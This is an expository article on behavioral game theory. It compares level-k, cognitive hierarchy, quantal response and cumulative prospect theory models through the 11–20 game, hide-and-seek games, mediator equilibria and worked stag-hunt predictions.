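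The only symmetric equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where every number that players sometimes request earns 20 shekels on average. Requesting 19 earns this average if the other player requests 20 with probability 5%, because a 5% chance of the bonus makes up for the missing shekel. Requesting 18 earns it if the other player requests 19 with probability 10%, and so on.

The original version had 108 players, all economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. In a second version, a player who asked for 20 also got the bonus if the other player asked for 11. In a third version, every number below 20 paid 17 shekels before any bonus, so going below 19 cost nothing extra.

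| | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 11–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, if level 0 asks for 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–9 |
| Equilibrium, first two versions | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Original version | 6% | 12% | 30% | 32% | 6% | 1% | 13% |
| 20 can earn the bonus | 13% | 47% | 22% | 10% | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Equal cost below 20 | 15% | 40% | 21% | 9% | 4% | 4% | 8% |

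In the original version, 74% of players chose 17, 18 or 19, whereas 45% would in equilibrium. Arad and Rubinstein asked the players afterwards to explain their choices in writing. Almost everyone who chose 18 or 19 described level-k reasoning, as did 77% of those who chose 17. Only one player described four steps, and those who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed. In the third version, people stopped after even fewer steps, so the money lost by choosing lower numbers does not explain why so few go past level 3.

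The game was designed to invite this kind of thinking, so we can't infer from it how often people reason this way in other games. Its results are more useful as an upper bound on how many steps people take. If students rarely take a fourth step in a game this simple, level-4 players should be rare in more complicated ones. Even in this game, the model that Arad and Rubinstein fitted with levels 0 to 3 treated 32% of the choices as random.

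The frequencies also conflict with the hierarchy at τ = 1.5. Level-3 players in that model think that 41% of opponents choose 19 and 31% choose 18, so they choose 18, as do level-4 players. The model therefore predicts that only about 2% of players choose 17, the most popular number in the experiment. Arad and Rubinstein estimate τ = 2.36 for this game, and at that value level 3 and every higher level choose 17. They found no sign in the written explanations that players were weighing several lower levels at once, but they acknowledge that players may not have mentioned the less common levels.

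### What do level-0 players do?

Every prediction in both models depends on level-0 behavior. If level-0 players in the guessing game average 50, a guess of 33.3 is level 1. If they average 75, perhaps because high numbers attract attention, the same guess is level 2 in the level-k model. A researcher who chooses the level-0 behavior after seeing the data can make many results look like a few steps of reasoning.

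Hide-and-seek games are a good test of assumptions about level-0 players. One player hides a prize behind one of several labels, and the other tries to find it. If level-0 players choose at random, higher-level players have no reason to prefer any label, so Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri proposed in 2007 that level-0 players favor labels that stand out. Their model fitted the data, but when Wolff (2017) measured which labels stand out in four separate experiments, the model did not explain behavior with any of the four measures. Changing the model so that players follow what stands out only when payoffs are equal restored the fit for hide-and-seek. Neither version could account for behavior in a discoordination game, where the players want to choose different labels. Arad and Rubinstein cite another reason for doubt: Stefan Penczynski analyzed people's arguments in the same hide-and-seek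 game and found no common starting point.

Level-0 players may behave differently from how others imagine them. Higher-level choices depend on the imagined behavior, so the models would still work if nobody were actually at level 0. In 2014, Burchardi and Penczynski introduced a method for measuring both the actual and the imagined behavior. Two teammates share their earnings equally. Each sends the other a suggested decision and a message arguing for it, before seeing the other's suggestion or message. Both then make a final decision, and the computer randomly picks one of the two to count for the team. The message is the only way to influence the teammate, so each player has a reason to explain their thinking.

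Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) applied this method to both games with 72 University of Virginia students in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*. Research assistants first read each message without seeing the suggested choice. They noted the lowest level of reasoning it implied and any belief about unstrategic players from which that reasoning started. They then saw the suggestion and recorded the highest level consistent with both the message and the suggestion.

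In the guessing game, 35 students stated such a starting belief, averaging 57.6. The average in the 2014 experiment was 55.3, and both are significantly above the usual assumption of 50. The 11 students who were clearly at level 0 suggested 49.8 on average. As in 2014, statistical tests found no difference between the stated beliefs and the level-0 suggestions. But with only 11 level-0 students, whose suggestions ranged from 1 to 100, the tests could easily miss a gap of eight points.

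The second game was a variant of the 11–20 game from a 2018 study by Jacob Goeree, Philippos Louis and Jingjing Zhang. Players see the numbers in a row of boxes running from 19 down to 11, with 20 at the right-hand end. A player wins the bonus by choosing the box immediately to the left of the opponent's. If level-0 players choose 20, level 1 chooses 11, level 2 chooses 12, and only a level-9 player chooses 19. Yet people mostly choose 19 and 20. Goeree, Louis and Zhang explain this with a model in which players respond noisily and expect noise from others at every level of reasoning.

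Wang, Ahmed and colleagues found the same concentration on 19 and 20 but explain it differently. They classified 31 students as level 0, of whom 39% suggested 20 and 26% suggested 19. Against this group, undercutting 20 by choosing 11 earns 11 plus 39% of the bonus, which averages less than 19. The best response is 19, so on this account the supposed level-9 players are level-1 players. The best response to 19 is 20.

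However, level-1 players respond to what they believe level-0 players will do, and the students' beliefs were less accurate in this game. The 21 students who stated a starting belief put an average of 70% of the weight on 20, while 39% of level-0 players suggested it, and the difference is statistically significant. A player with that average belief would expect to earn 25 by choosing 11 and only about 21 by choosing 19. The beliefs therefore explain the popularity of 19 much less well than the level-0 choices do. Much of its popularity may come from a simpler motive, securing a safe payoff, which 34 of the 47 students who chose 19 or 20 mentioned.

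### Do people think further when more is at stake?

Arad and Rubinstein infer that people stop at level 3 because they don't expect others to take more than two steps. People may instead stop because further thinking isn't worth the effort. Camerer and colleagues suggested in 2004 that future work could derive the shares f(k) by weighing the benefits of thinking harder against the effort it takes. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016), Alaoui and Penta developed a model in which each player makes this trade-off.

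Let c(k) be the mental effort required for the kth step of reasoning and v(k) the value of that step, which depends on the payoffs. The player takes steps in order and stops before the first one for which c(k) exceeds v(k). Players do not look further ahead, because they cannot know the value of reasoning they have not yet done. A player may therefore stop just before a step that would have made the rest of the game obvious.

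The number of reasoning steps a person has taken is only an upper limit on the level at which they play. A player who has taken four steps but expects the opponent to stop after one will play at level 2. The same player will play at level 4 against an opponent who seems more sophisticated, because they cannot imagine reasoning beyond their own. The ordinary level-k model does not distinguish between players who cannot think further and players who see no reason to.

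In a 2014 version of the paper, Alaoui and Penta report a test with 120 students in Barcelona, using a modified 11–20 game. Two players who chose the same number each received 10 extra tokens, so the best response to 11 was 11 and the chain of reasoning ended there. The bonus for being exactly one below the opponent was 20 tokens in some rounds and 80 in others, with each token worth 5 euro cents. Students learned no results until the session ended.

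Half of the students knew one another only as "math and sciences" or "humanities". The others had taken a reasoning test and were labeled "high" or "low". Each student played against someone from their own group and someone from the other. In a third condition, the student played against a number that a member of the other group had chosen when playing against someone else in that group. This condition tested whether people consider what their opponents believe.

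Raising the bonus lowered the average choice in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.2. With the smaller bonus, students in the math and high-scoring groups averaged 17.3 against their own group, 17.7 against the other group and 17.9 in the third condition. Only the difference between 17.3 and 17.9 was clearly significant. The humanities and low-scoring students chose similar numbers against everyone, as they would if they were already thinking as far as they could. With the larger bonus, the opponent no longer had a consistent effect on choices.

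The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small. Quadrupling the bonus lowered the average choice by about one step at most, and some of that drop may not come from further thinking. Consider a player who thinks the opponent will choose 19 with probability 45% and 18 with probability 55%. With a bonus of 20, choosing 18 pays 32.5 on average and 17 pays 28. With a bonus of 80, 17 pays 61 and 18 pays 59.5. The larger bonus moves this player from 18 to 17 with the same beliefs. Decision times could help separate the two explanations, and *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times* extends the model by linking steps of reasoning to thinking time.

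The model also offers an explanation for the matching pennies results that quantal response equilibrium (QRE) could not reproduce. When the large prize is $3.20, a row player thinking in steps alternates between Top and Bottom. Alaoui and Penta set the value of another step equal to the most the player could gain by choosing differently. This is $2.80 for a player leaning toward Bottom but only 40 cents for one leaning toward Top, so players tend to keep thinking at Bottom and stop at Top. When the prize is 44 cents, the values are 4 cents at Bottom and 40 cents at Top, so players tend to stop at Bottom instead.

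With two types of player, one more sophisticated than the other, the model predicts that 83% choose Top in the first case and 0% in the second. The observed shares were 96% and 8%. The model does about as well as QRE can in the first case and much better in the second. Alaoui and Penta describe the share of less sophisticated players, 32%, as the model's single free parameter, which they set to match the column players' choices at $3.20. But they also used those choices to decide how many steps apart the two types must be, so the model was more flexible in fitting the data than that description suggests.

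## What happens to a game when players follow prospect theory?

Unlike level-k players, players who follow prospect theory may predict others perfectly, but they value the possible outcomes differently. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), the 1992 version, describes these values with two functions. The first applies to a gain or loss x, measured from a reference point:

v(x) = x^0.88 if x is zero or more

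v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 if x is negative

The exponent makes each extra dollar matter slightly less than the one before, for gains and losses alike. The factor of 2.25 is loss aversion, which makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. The second function turns a probability p into a weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 13%, a 50% chance gets 42% and a 95% chance gets 79%. Tversky and Kahneman estimated both values of γ from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. The published parameters are the medians across students.

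### Valuing a gamble

One of Tversky and Kahneman's examples is a bet on a die roll. If the number is even, the player wins that many dollars, and if it is odd, the player pays that many.

CPT applies w to cumulative probabilities. The weight of a gain is w applied to the chance of doing at least that well, minus w applied to the chance of doing better. For example, if the chance of winning $4 or more is 1/3 and the chance of winning $6, the only larger prize, is 1/6, the weight on $4 is w(1/3) − w(1/6), or 0.336 − 0.239. Losses work the same way, using the chances of doing at least that badly and of doing worse.

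| Result | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $6 | 4.84 | 0.239 | 1.16 |
| Win $4 | 3.39 | 0.097 | 0.33 |
| Win $2 | 1.84 | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Lose $1 | −2.25 | 0.105 | −0.24 |
| Lose $3 | −5.92 | 0.119 | −0.70 |
| Lose $5 | −9.27 | 0.231 | −2.14 |

The bet is worth about −1.4 to the player, who turns it down even though it earns 50 cents on average. Each result has a probability of 0.167, but the best and worst results get more weight than that and the others get less. The weights add up to 0.87 rather than 1, as often happens when a gamble mixes gains and losses, because gains and losses are weighted separately.

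The median parameters do not reproduce every median choice. They imply that a player needs a possible gain of $274 to accept an even chance of losing $100, but the median student asked for $202.

The original 1979 theory weighted each outcome's probability separately, so it could value a lottery with many outcomes above a sure amount larger than any of its prizes. For example, in a lottery with ten equally likely prizes from $90 to $99, each 10% chance gets a weight of 18.6%. The weights add up to 186%, which makes the lottery seem better than a certain $100. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) avoids this mistake because its weights always add up to 100% when all the outcomes are gains.

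### From gambles to games

In a game, the probabilities a player weights come from the other players' choices. If each of the others chooses one action with certainty, probability weighting has no effect, and a player with any increasing value function prefers the action with the highest payoff. Phade and Anantharam (2017) note in *On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria* that the pure Nash equilibria are therefore the same as under expected utility. In the stag hunt, both hunters choosing Stag and both choosing Hare remain equilibria, although how likely a hunter must think the other is to choose Stag before choosing it too can change.

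Prospect theory changes mixed equilibria. In the matching pennies game with a $3.20 prize, the row player is indifferent under expected utility when the column player chooses Left with probability 12.5%. Under cumulative prospect theory (CPT), if players count every payoff as a gain from zero, that probability falls to about 5%, because the row player overweights a small chance of winning the large prize. When the prize is 44 cents, CPT raises the probability from 91% to 98%. Real column players chose Left 16% of the time in the first game and 80% in the second, so CPT moves both predictions further from the data. CPT also still predicts that the row player chooses Top 50% of the time, so in equilibrium it cannot explain why 96% of row players chose Top when the prize was $3.20.

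*Non-cooperative game theory under prospect theory* (Keskin, 2016) found a similar limit in sealed-bid auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. People in experiments tend to bid too much. Probability weighting of the usual shape can partly explain why bidders who value the item highly do this, but it cannot explain all of the overbidding.

Phade and Anantharam show that CPT with fixed reference points preserves the basic equilibrium structure of games with two players and two actions each. If neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the other, coordination games still have two pure equilibria and one mixed equilibrium, and games like matching pennies still have a single mixed one.

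Larger games can lose equilibria when players are risk-averse. *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2025) studies electricity users who benefit when their total consumption is close to a shared target. Each user also faces a random cost for departing from their own planned consumption. If users care only about average payoffs, infinitely many ways of dividing the total are equilibria. If they all have the same risk-averse value function and face the same price, one version of the model has a single equilibrium, in which everyone departs from their plan by the same amount. This value function has no reference point or loss aversion, so ordinary risk aversion would have the same effect.

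### Preferring to toss a coin

Under expected utility, someone who is indifferent between two actions is equally willing to toss a coin to choose between them. This follows from betweenness, the property that a random mixture of two gambles is never better than the better one or worse than the worse one. The usual account of mixed strategies relies on this property, but players who follow cumulative prospect theory (CPT) can violate it by ranking a mixture above both gambles or below both.

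Phade and Anantharam (2020), in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, describe a player, Alice, with two actions. The first gives a 34% chance of $20,000 and the second a 17% chance of $30,000. Under cumulative prospect theory, with a value function and probability weights chosen for the example, the first is worth 969 to her and the second 932. But if she chooses the first with probability 16/17 and the second with probability 1/17, she has a 32% chance of $20,000 and a 1% chance of $30,000. This mixture is worth 1,023 to her, more than either action alone, because she gives so much weight to the 1% chance.

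Alice can get this benefit only if she commits to the result. If she tosses a biased coin and the coin selects the second action, the 1% chance becomes 17%, so she now prefers the first action and will ignore the coin. She needs a machine or a trusted person to make the random choice and carry it out for her. Phade and Anantharam call this a black-box strategy.

A player can also prefer either of two gambles to a mixture of them. In another of their examples, taken from Keskin, a player values two gambles at exactly 2.000 each but an even mixture of them at 1.985, and so would pay a little to avoid a coin toss between them.

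Phade and Anantharam prove that a CPT player satisfies betweenness only if w(p) = p for every probability, for both gains and losses. CPT then reduces to expected utility, with v as the utility function. The proof starts from pairs of gambles that the player values equally. Betweenness requires the player to value every mixture of the two gambles equally too, and since we can choose the prizes freely, this restricts w across the whole range of probabilities. Only a straight line satisfies all the restrictions. Loss aversion and a curved value function are compatible with betweenness as long as the reference point is fixed, so violations of betweenness come entirely from probability weighting.

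### Four kinds of equilibrium

A mixed strategy can describe a player who deliberately randomizes, or a player who picks one action while the others are unsure which. Under expected utility, both interpretations give the same equilibria, but with CPT players they lead to different ones. Phade and Anantharam define four kinds of equilibrium.

| Equilibrium | What each player does | What the others believe | Always exists? |
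|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash | Picks an action | They know the action | No |
| Mixed action Nash | Picks an action | They assign probabilities to the actions | Yes |
| Black-box strategy Nash | Commits to a random device | They know the device's probabilities | No |
| Mixed black-box strategy Nash | Commits to a random device | They are unsure which device | Yes |

The second kind is Keskin's CPT equilibrium, in which a player values a mixed strategy at the plain average of its actions' CPT values. Players weight their opponents' probabilities but not their own, so they have no reason to prefer or avoid randomizing. Keskin proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium, and the argument is much like the one for ordinary Nash equilibrium.

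A small game shows how the third kind can fail to exist. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

The column player uses expected utility, and the row player uses cumulative prospect theory with strong probability weighting. If the column player chooses Right less than 34% of the time, the row player's best device always picks Top. Above 34%, it picks Bottom at least 99.6% of the time. Near the switching point, it leaves a small chance of Top because the row player overweights the small chance of getting 4. The column player is willing to mix only if the row player's device picks the two actions about equally often, which the best device never does. If the row player chooses Top, the column player wants Right. The row player then wants Bottom, the column player then wants Left, and the row player returns to Top.

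The column player's uncertainty about the row player's device solves this. Suppose the column player chooses Right 34% of the time and thinks the row player is about equally likely to have either device. The column player then expects Top half the time on average, and is indifferent. In Keskin's equilibrium the column player also expects Top half the time, but chooses Right 38% of the time. If both players maximized expected utility, the column player would choose Right 50% of the time.

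Most laboratory players pick an action themselves, without a machine that commits them to a random choice, so Keskin's definition seems to suit experiments best. The black-box versions fit situations where people use a random procedure to make a decision for them, such as a lottery for inspections.

The definitions help explain why papers on the subject can seem to disagree. In *On prospects and games*, Rindone, Greco and Di Gaetano (2013) conclude that a two-player, two-action game without dominant strategies may have no equilibrium for some parameter values. Whether a game has an equilibrium depends partly on which probabilities the players distort.

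### Following private advice

Players can also coordinate through a mediator. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. If no one has a reason to disobey, the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. Keskin's *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences* extends this idea to CPT players.

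Under expected utility, a mediator who has two correlated equilibria can secretly toss a coin to decide which to use, and the result is another correlated equilibrium. With CPT players this can fail. In their 2017 paper, Phade and Anantharam give a game in which the set of correlated equilibria is in two separate pieces. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 69 | 61 | 20 |
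| Center | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Bottom | 101 | 41 | 0 |

Suppose the mediator recommends Top, and the row player then thinks there is a 40% chance that the other player will choose Red. The row player will obey if the chance of Yellow is zero or 10%, but not if it is 5%. A 5% chance of Yellow gets a weight of 18% for someone choosing Center, because Yellow is then the best result, but less than 3% for someone choosing Top, because it is then the middle result. A small chance of Yellow therefore makes Center more attractive than Top, while a larger chance makes Top attractive enough that the row player obeys again.

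A mediator who mixed an equilibrium from one piece with an equilibrium from the other could give advice that the row player would reject. Phade and Anantharam show that when each player has two actions and a fixed reference point, any mixture of correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so this cannot happen.

### Choosing dominated actions

An action is dominated if some other strategy gives a higher payoff whatever the opponents do. *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies* (Metzger and Rieger, 2018) reports that players who follow cumulative prospect theory (CPT) may choose dominated actions, while players who follow the original prospect theory do not. This is surprising, since psychologists and economists usually prefer CPT because it respects dominance between gambles.

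The following game is adapted from one of theirs. The numbers are the row player's values after applying v, with a reference point of zero.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Middle | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Bottom | 0 | 3 |

Choosing Top half the time and Bottom half the time averages 1.5 against either action, so it dominates Middle, which gives 1.4 for certain. No expected-utility player with these values would choose Middle. But suppose a CPT player thinks Left and Right are equally likely. Top's 50% chance of 3 gets a weight of 0.42, so Top is worth 1.26, as is Bottom, and the player chooses Middle. In Metzger and Rieger's own version, Middle is worth only 1, so a player would need much stronger probability weighting than the 1992 estimate to choose it.

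As applied to games here, the original theory treats Middle as two separate outcomes, each paying 1.4, one if the opponent chooses Left and one if the opponent chooses Right. Each outcome gets a weight of 0.42, so Middle is worth only 1.18, less than either Top or Bottom. In any game treated this way, the opponents' possible choices and their weights are the same whichever action a player considers, so an action that is worse than another in every case stays worse after weighting. In the lottery with ten prizes, by contrast, the two options had different numbers of outcomes, and their weights did not match.

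Metzger and Rieger conclude that original prospect theory may be mathematically preferable to cumulative prospect theory (CPT) for games, but the example only weakly supports this. Players who follow the original theory avoid Middle because they value a certain 1.4 at less than 1.4, which is hard to defend. A CPT player who chooses Middle prefers a certain 1.4 to an even chance of 3 or nothing, which is ordinary caution. Middle looks irrational only if we weight values by undistorted probabilities, which CPT players do not do.

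Their stronger claim is that CPT players may choose an action even when another single action pays more in every case. In their example, one action always pays 5, while the other pays 6 or 7 with equal probability. The reference point is 7. With v(x) = x and a weight of 0.354 on each outcome, the second action is worth 0.354 × (6 + 7), or about 4.6, so the player chooses the first.

However, this result depends on giving the reference point a value of 7. Tversky and Kahneman's theory requires a value of zero, and the example then fails. The first action becomes a certain loss of 2 and the second an even chance of losing 1 or breaking even, so any CPT player prefers the second. When weights add up to less than 1, the missing weight counts as an outcome worth zero. This causes no distortion when the reference point is worth zero, but in the example it acts like an extra loss of 7. Phade and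 Anantharam note that CPT satisfies strict monotonicity, meaning that improving any possible outcome of a gamble makes the gamble better. With a fixed reference point, CPT players therefore never choose an action that pays less than another single action in every case.

### Where does the reference point come from?

In an experiment on gambles, the researcher can set the reference point by describing outcomes as gains or losses. In a game, the reference point could be a player's current wealth, a safe payoff such as the hare in a stag hunt, what the opponent gets, or what the player expected to get. The last two depend on how people play, so a reference point based on either can change with the strategies.

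Metzger and Rieger prove that an equilibrium always exists if the reference point changes continuously with the players' strategies. They also show that a jump in the reference point can leave even a single person without a best choice. Suppose someone can choose between payoffs of 1 and 2, and may randomize. If there is any chance of getting 1, the reference point is 1, and a payoff of 2 feels like a gain. If 2 is certain, the reference point rises to 2 and the gain disappears. The person therefore wants the chance of getting 1 to be as small as possible but not zero, and no choice is best because that chance can always be made smaller.

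A well-known way to set the reference point is to equate it with what the player expects. Shalev's *Loss Aversion Equilibrium* (1997) starts from ordinary utilities and penalizes any payoff x below the reference point r, making it worth x − λ(r − x). Here λ measures loss aversion, not precision. The reference point is consistent if the average payoff, after penalties, equals r.

For example, take an even chance of 4 or 0, with λ = 1.25, so that the value function is 2.25 times as steep for losses as for gains. The consistent reference point solves

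r = ½ · 4 + ½ · (0 − 1.25r)

which gives r = 1.23. A certain payoff of 2 has a consistent reference point of 2, so the player prefers it to the gamble, even though both have the same expected utility before the penalty. There is always exactly one consistent reference point, because raising r can only increase the penalties and lower the average.

In a loss-aversion equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy, and every player's reference point is consistent with the players' strategies. Shalev proved that every game has such an equilibrium if players keep their reference points fixed while they consider a change. Whether they instead adjust their reference points to the change makes no difference in simultaneous games, but it can matter in games with several stages where players learn new information as they play.

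If a game has no chance events, its pure Nash equilibria are also loss-aversion equilibria, since players who get exactly what they expect have no losses. Other equilibria may appear or disappear. Greater loss aversion in one player can raise or lower that player's own payoff or anyone else's. Shalev's model leaves out probability weighting, so it includes only part of CPT. Dato, Grunewald and Müller (2015), in *Expectation-Based Loss Aversion and Strategic Interaction*, similarly analyze games using a later theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which expectations also determine what counts as a loss.

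### Could these preferences survive competition?

Rieger (2014), in *Evolutionary stability of prospect theory preferences*, argues that players who distort probabilities need not lose out over time in games, even if the distortion leads to worse decisions. A population of prospect-theory players can be stable against players who distort probabilities less, both in simple games with two actions and in the war of attrition, in which two rivals wait for each other to give up. Rieger's 2009 working paper called these preferences evolutionarily stable, while the published version calls them "(semi-)evolutionarily stable".

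This is possible because a player's preferences can affect how opponents behave. Suppose two players compete for a resource, and each can fight or share. A player who fights gets 3 if the other shares and 0 if the other fights. A player who shares gets 2 if the other shares and 1 if the other fights. Evolution depends on these actual payoffs, whatever the players think of them.

In the mixed equilibrium between two expected-utility players, each fights half the time and earns 1.5 on average. Players with the 1992 probability weights and v(x) = x are more cautious because they give too little weight to a moderate chance of winning 3. In their mixed equilibrium with each other, they fight only 35% of the time and earn about 1.75. If an expected-utility player enters a population of these cautious players, each opponent must fight half the time to keep the newcomer indifferent between fighting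 and not fighting, so the newcomer earns only 1.5. Newcomers therefore do worse than the existing population and cannot spread.

This reasoning holds only if each pair reaches the mixed equilibrium that fits both players' preferences, so opponents must recognize the newcomer. If they didn't, they would keep fighting 35% of the time. The newcomer could then fight every time, earn 1.94 and spread through the population.

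Herold and Netzer suggest in *Second-Best Probability Weighting* that if evolution has given people a distorted value function, distorted probabilities may partly make up for it, and correcting only the probabilities could make decisions worse. For example, a value function that flattens for large gains makes people undervalue a small chance of a large prize, and overweighting that chance offsets some of the error. This explanation does not involve opponents, so if it is correct, probability weighting could have evolved in decisions about food or weather and later carried over into games.

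## What does each model predict in a stag hunt?

In the original stag hunt, Stag pays 5 or −1 and Hare pays 1. If the other hunter chooses Stag with probability p, Stag's expected payoff exceeds Hare's by 6p − 2, so the belief threshold is 1/3. If Hare pays 3 instead, the difference is 6p − 4 and the threshold is 2/3. The table shows what the models predict in both versions. The rows for cumulative prospect theory (CPT) use the 1992 parameters and measure gains and losses from zero.

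| Model | Hare pays 1 | Hare pays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, pure equilibria | All Stag or all Hare | All Stag or all Hare |
| Nash, mixed equilibrium | 33% Stag | 67% Stag |
| Level-k, level 1 and above | Stag | Hare |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 89% Stag | 11% Stag |
| QRE, principal branch, λ = 0.3 | 63% Stag | 37% Stag |
| QRE, principal branch, λ = 1 | 98% Stag | 2% Stag |
| CPT, pure equilibria | All Stag or all Hare | All Stag or all Hare |
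| CPT, mixed equilibrium | 58% Stag | 91% Stag |
| CPT with level-k, level 1 and above | Hare | Hare |

In the cognitive hierarchy, level-1 players expect their opponent to choose at random. Stag then earns 2 on average, so when a hare is worth 1 they choose Stag, as does every higher level. The 22% of players at level 0 choose Stag half the time, which brings the overall share choosing Stag to 89%. When a hare is worth 3, everyone above level 0 chooses Hare instead.

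A symmetric quantal response equilibrium (QRE) solves p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(6p − 2))), where p is the probability of choosing Stag. At λ = 0.3 the solution is 63%, because Stag's expected payoff is about 1.8 higher than Hare's when 63% choose Stag, and that difference leads 63% to choose it. The equation has only one solution when λ is below about 1.56. At λ = 2 it has three, at 2%, 24% and almost 100%, and the principal branch leads to the highest. In the version with the better hare, Hare beats Stag by 6q − 2 if the other hunter chooses Hare with probability q, so the percentages for Stag and Hare swap from the original game.

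For a CPT hunter, a gain of 5 has a value of 4.12 and a loss of 1 has a value of −2.25. Against a random partner, the gain gets a weight of 0.42 and the loss a weight of 0.45. Stag is therefore worth 1.73 − 1.02 = 0.71, which is less than the sure value of 1 from a hare. A level-1 CPT hunter chooses Hare, and so does every hunter at a higher level. To choose Stag, this hunter needs to be 58% sure that the partner will do the same, or 91% sure if a hare is worth 3. But both pure equilibria remain, so prospect theory does not by itself select either one.

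### What raises a prospect-theory hunter's threshold?

CPT changes the stag hunt in three ways, and it is possible to add them separately.

| Features included | Belief threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Probability weighting | 0.30 |
| Diminishing value | 0.39 |
| Loss aversion | 0.45 |
| Diminishing value and loss aversion | 0.51 |
| All three | 0.58 |

Probability weighting lowers the threshold when it acts alone but raises it when combined with the other two. Without the other two, the hunter is close to indifferent when the chance of success is about 30%, which gets a weight of 32%, while the 70% chance of failure gets only 59%. With them, the hunter is indifferent when the chance of success is about one half, which gets too little weight. So whether probability weighting makes a hunter bolder depends on where the threshold would be without it.

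The level-1 hunter also switches from Stag to Hare by only a small margin. If the loss-aversion factor were lowered to about 1.7, to match the $202 that Tversky and Kahneman's median student wanted for risking $100, the threshold would be just above one half. With slightly less loss aversion, a level-1 hunter would choose Stag.

The reference point matters more. If hunters treat the hare as already theirs, the reference point is 1 and the threshold is 0.60, much the same as before. If they expect the worst and measure from −1, no outcome counts as a loss and the threshold falls to 0.42. If they feel entitled to the stag and measure from 5, it falls to 0.17, because settling for a hare is now a certain loss of 4 and people with these preferences will take risks to avoid one.

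The threshold can rise even when no payoff is a loss. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulate CPT players in a stag hunt where Stag yields 3 if the other player also chooses Stag and 0 otherwise. Hare yields 2 if the other player chooses Stag and 1 otherwise. They leave the CPT equilibria of this game as an open question, but the mixed equilibrium is easy to find with a reference point of zero. The threshold is 0.50 under expected value. Diminishing value raises it to 0.56, and probability weighting raises it further to 0.74, because a 74% chance gets a weight of only 56%.

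### Why do limited reasoning and noise both favor risk dominance?

Level-k, cognitive hierarchy and principal-branch QRE all predict the risk-dominant action, which is Stag when a hare is worth 1 and Hare when it is worth 3. The predictions match because all three models start from random play, and the risk-dominant action is the best response to random play.

Level-1 players respond to an opponent who chooses at random, so they choose the risk-dominant action by definition. Camerer and colleagues show that once one level chooses an action that is part of a pure equilibrium, every higher level does too. The next level faces the same mixture of opponents as the level below it, plus some who choose the equilibrium action, and that action is the best response to both groups.

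In QRE, the principal branch starts at a 50% probability of Stag when λ is zero. Against an opponent who chooses at random, Stag's expected payoff is 1 higher than Hare's, so a hunter with any positive λ chooses Stag more than half the time. A probability of 50% is therefore not a solution once λ is above zero, and the branch cannot cross it because it is continuous. The branch rises at first, so it stays above 50%, where Stag's advantage is always greater than 1. The probability of Stag therefore approaches 100% as λ grows.

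The same argument works for any symmetric coordination game with two players and two actions, whether players compare average payoffs or CPT values. A hunter with the 1992 parameters values Hare more than Stag against a partner who chooses at random, so noisy hunters of this kind would settle on Hare. Prospect theory can thus change which action limited or noisy players settle on, although it doesn't select an equilibrium itself.

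Economists often justify risk dominance with global games, which slightly perturb a game's payoffs so that repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves a single equilibrium. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, argue that level-k models provide a stronger behavioral basis for risk dominance in the simplest stag hunts. This is plausible because a level-1 player needs only one step of reasoning to reach the same action. They add that the two approaches may make different predictions in more complex games.

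These predictions depend on the assumed behavior of level-0 players. If level-1 players expected a level-0 opponent to choose Stag only 30% of the time, they would choose Hare, and so would all higher-level players.

### Which changes to the game make the predictions differ?

The models can predict the same most common action but different shares of players choosing it. If the value of a hare rises from 1 to 1.9, Stag is still slightly better against a random opponent, so the cognitive hierarchy prediction stays at 89%. But Stag's advantage against that opponent falls from 1 to 0.1, and the QRE prediction at λ = 0.3 falls from 63% to 51%. Once a hare is worth more than 2, the cognitive hierarchy prediction drops to 11%. Dividing every payoff in the original game by 6 leaves the cognitive hierarchy prediction unchanged, while the QRE prediction at λ = 1 falls from 98% to 56%.

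Adding a third hunter changes the predicted action from Stag to Hare. If catching the stag takes all three, a level-1 hunter thinks there is only a 25% chance that both of the others will choose Stag. This is below the 1/3 needed to make Stag the better choice, so the cognitive hierarchy prediction for Stag falls from 89% to 11%. The QRE prediction at λ = 1 falls from 98% to 13%. Camerer and colleagues use a similar example to explain why larger groups tend to end up at the worse equilibrium. In their game, the risky action pays 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise. Their model predicts that most people will choose it if the safe action pays less than 1/2 with two players, or less than 1/4 with three.

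Listing the safe action more than once can have the same effect. If there are three identical hare fields, a level-0 hunter chooses Stag a quarter of the time, so a level-1 hunter chooses a hare field. The principal branch also starts at a 25% chance of Stag and leads to Hare. The pure Nash equilibria still have both hunters choosing Stag or both hunting hares. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) gives a related example where adding a second outside option to a coordination game shifts the logit branch but not the Nash equilibrium.

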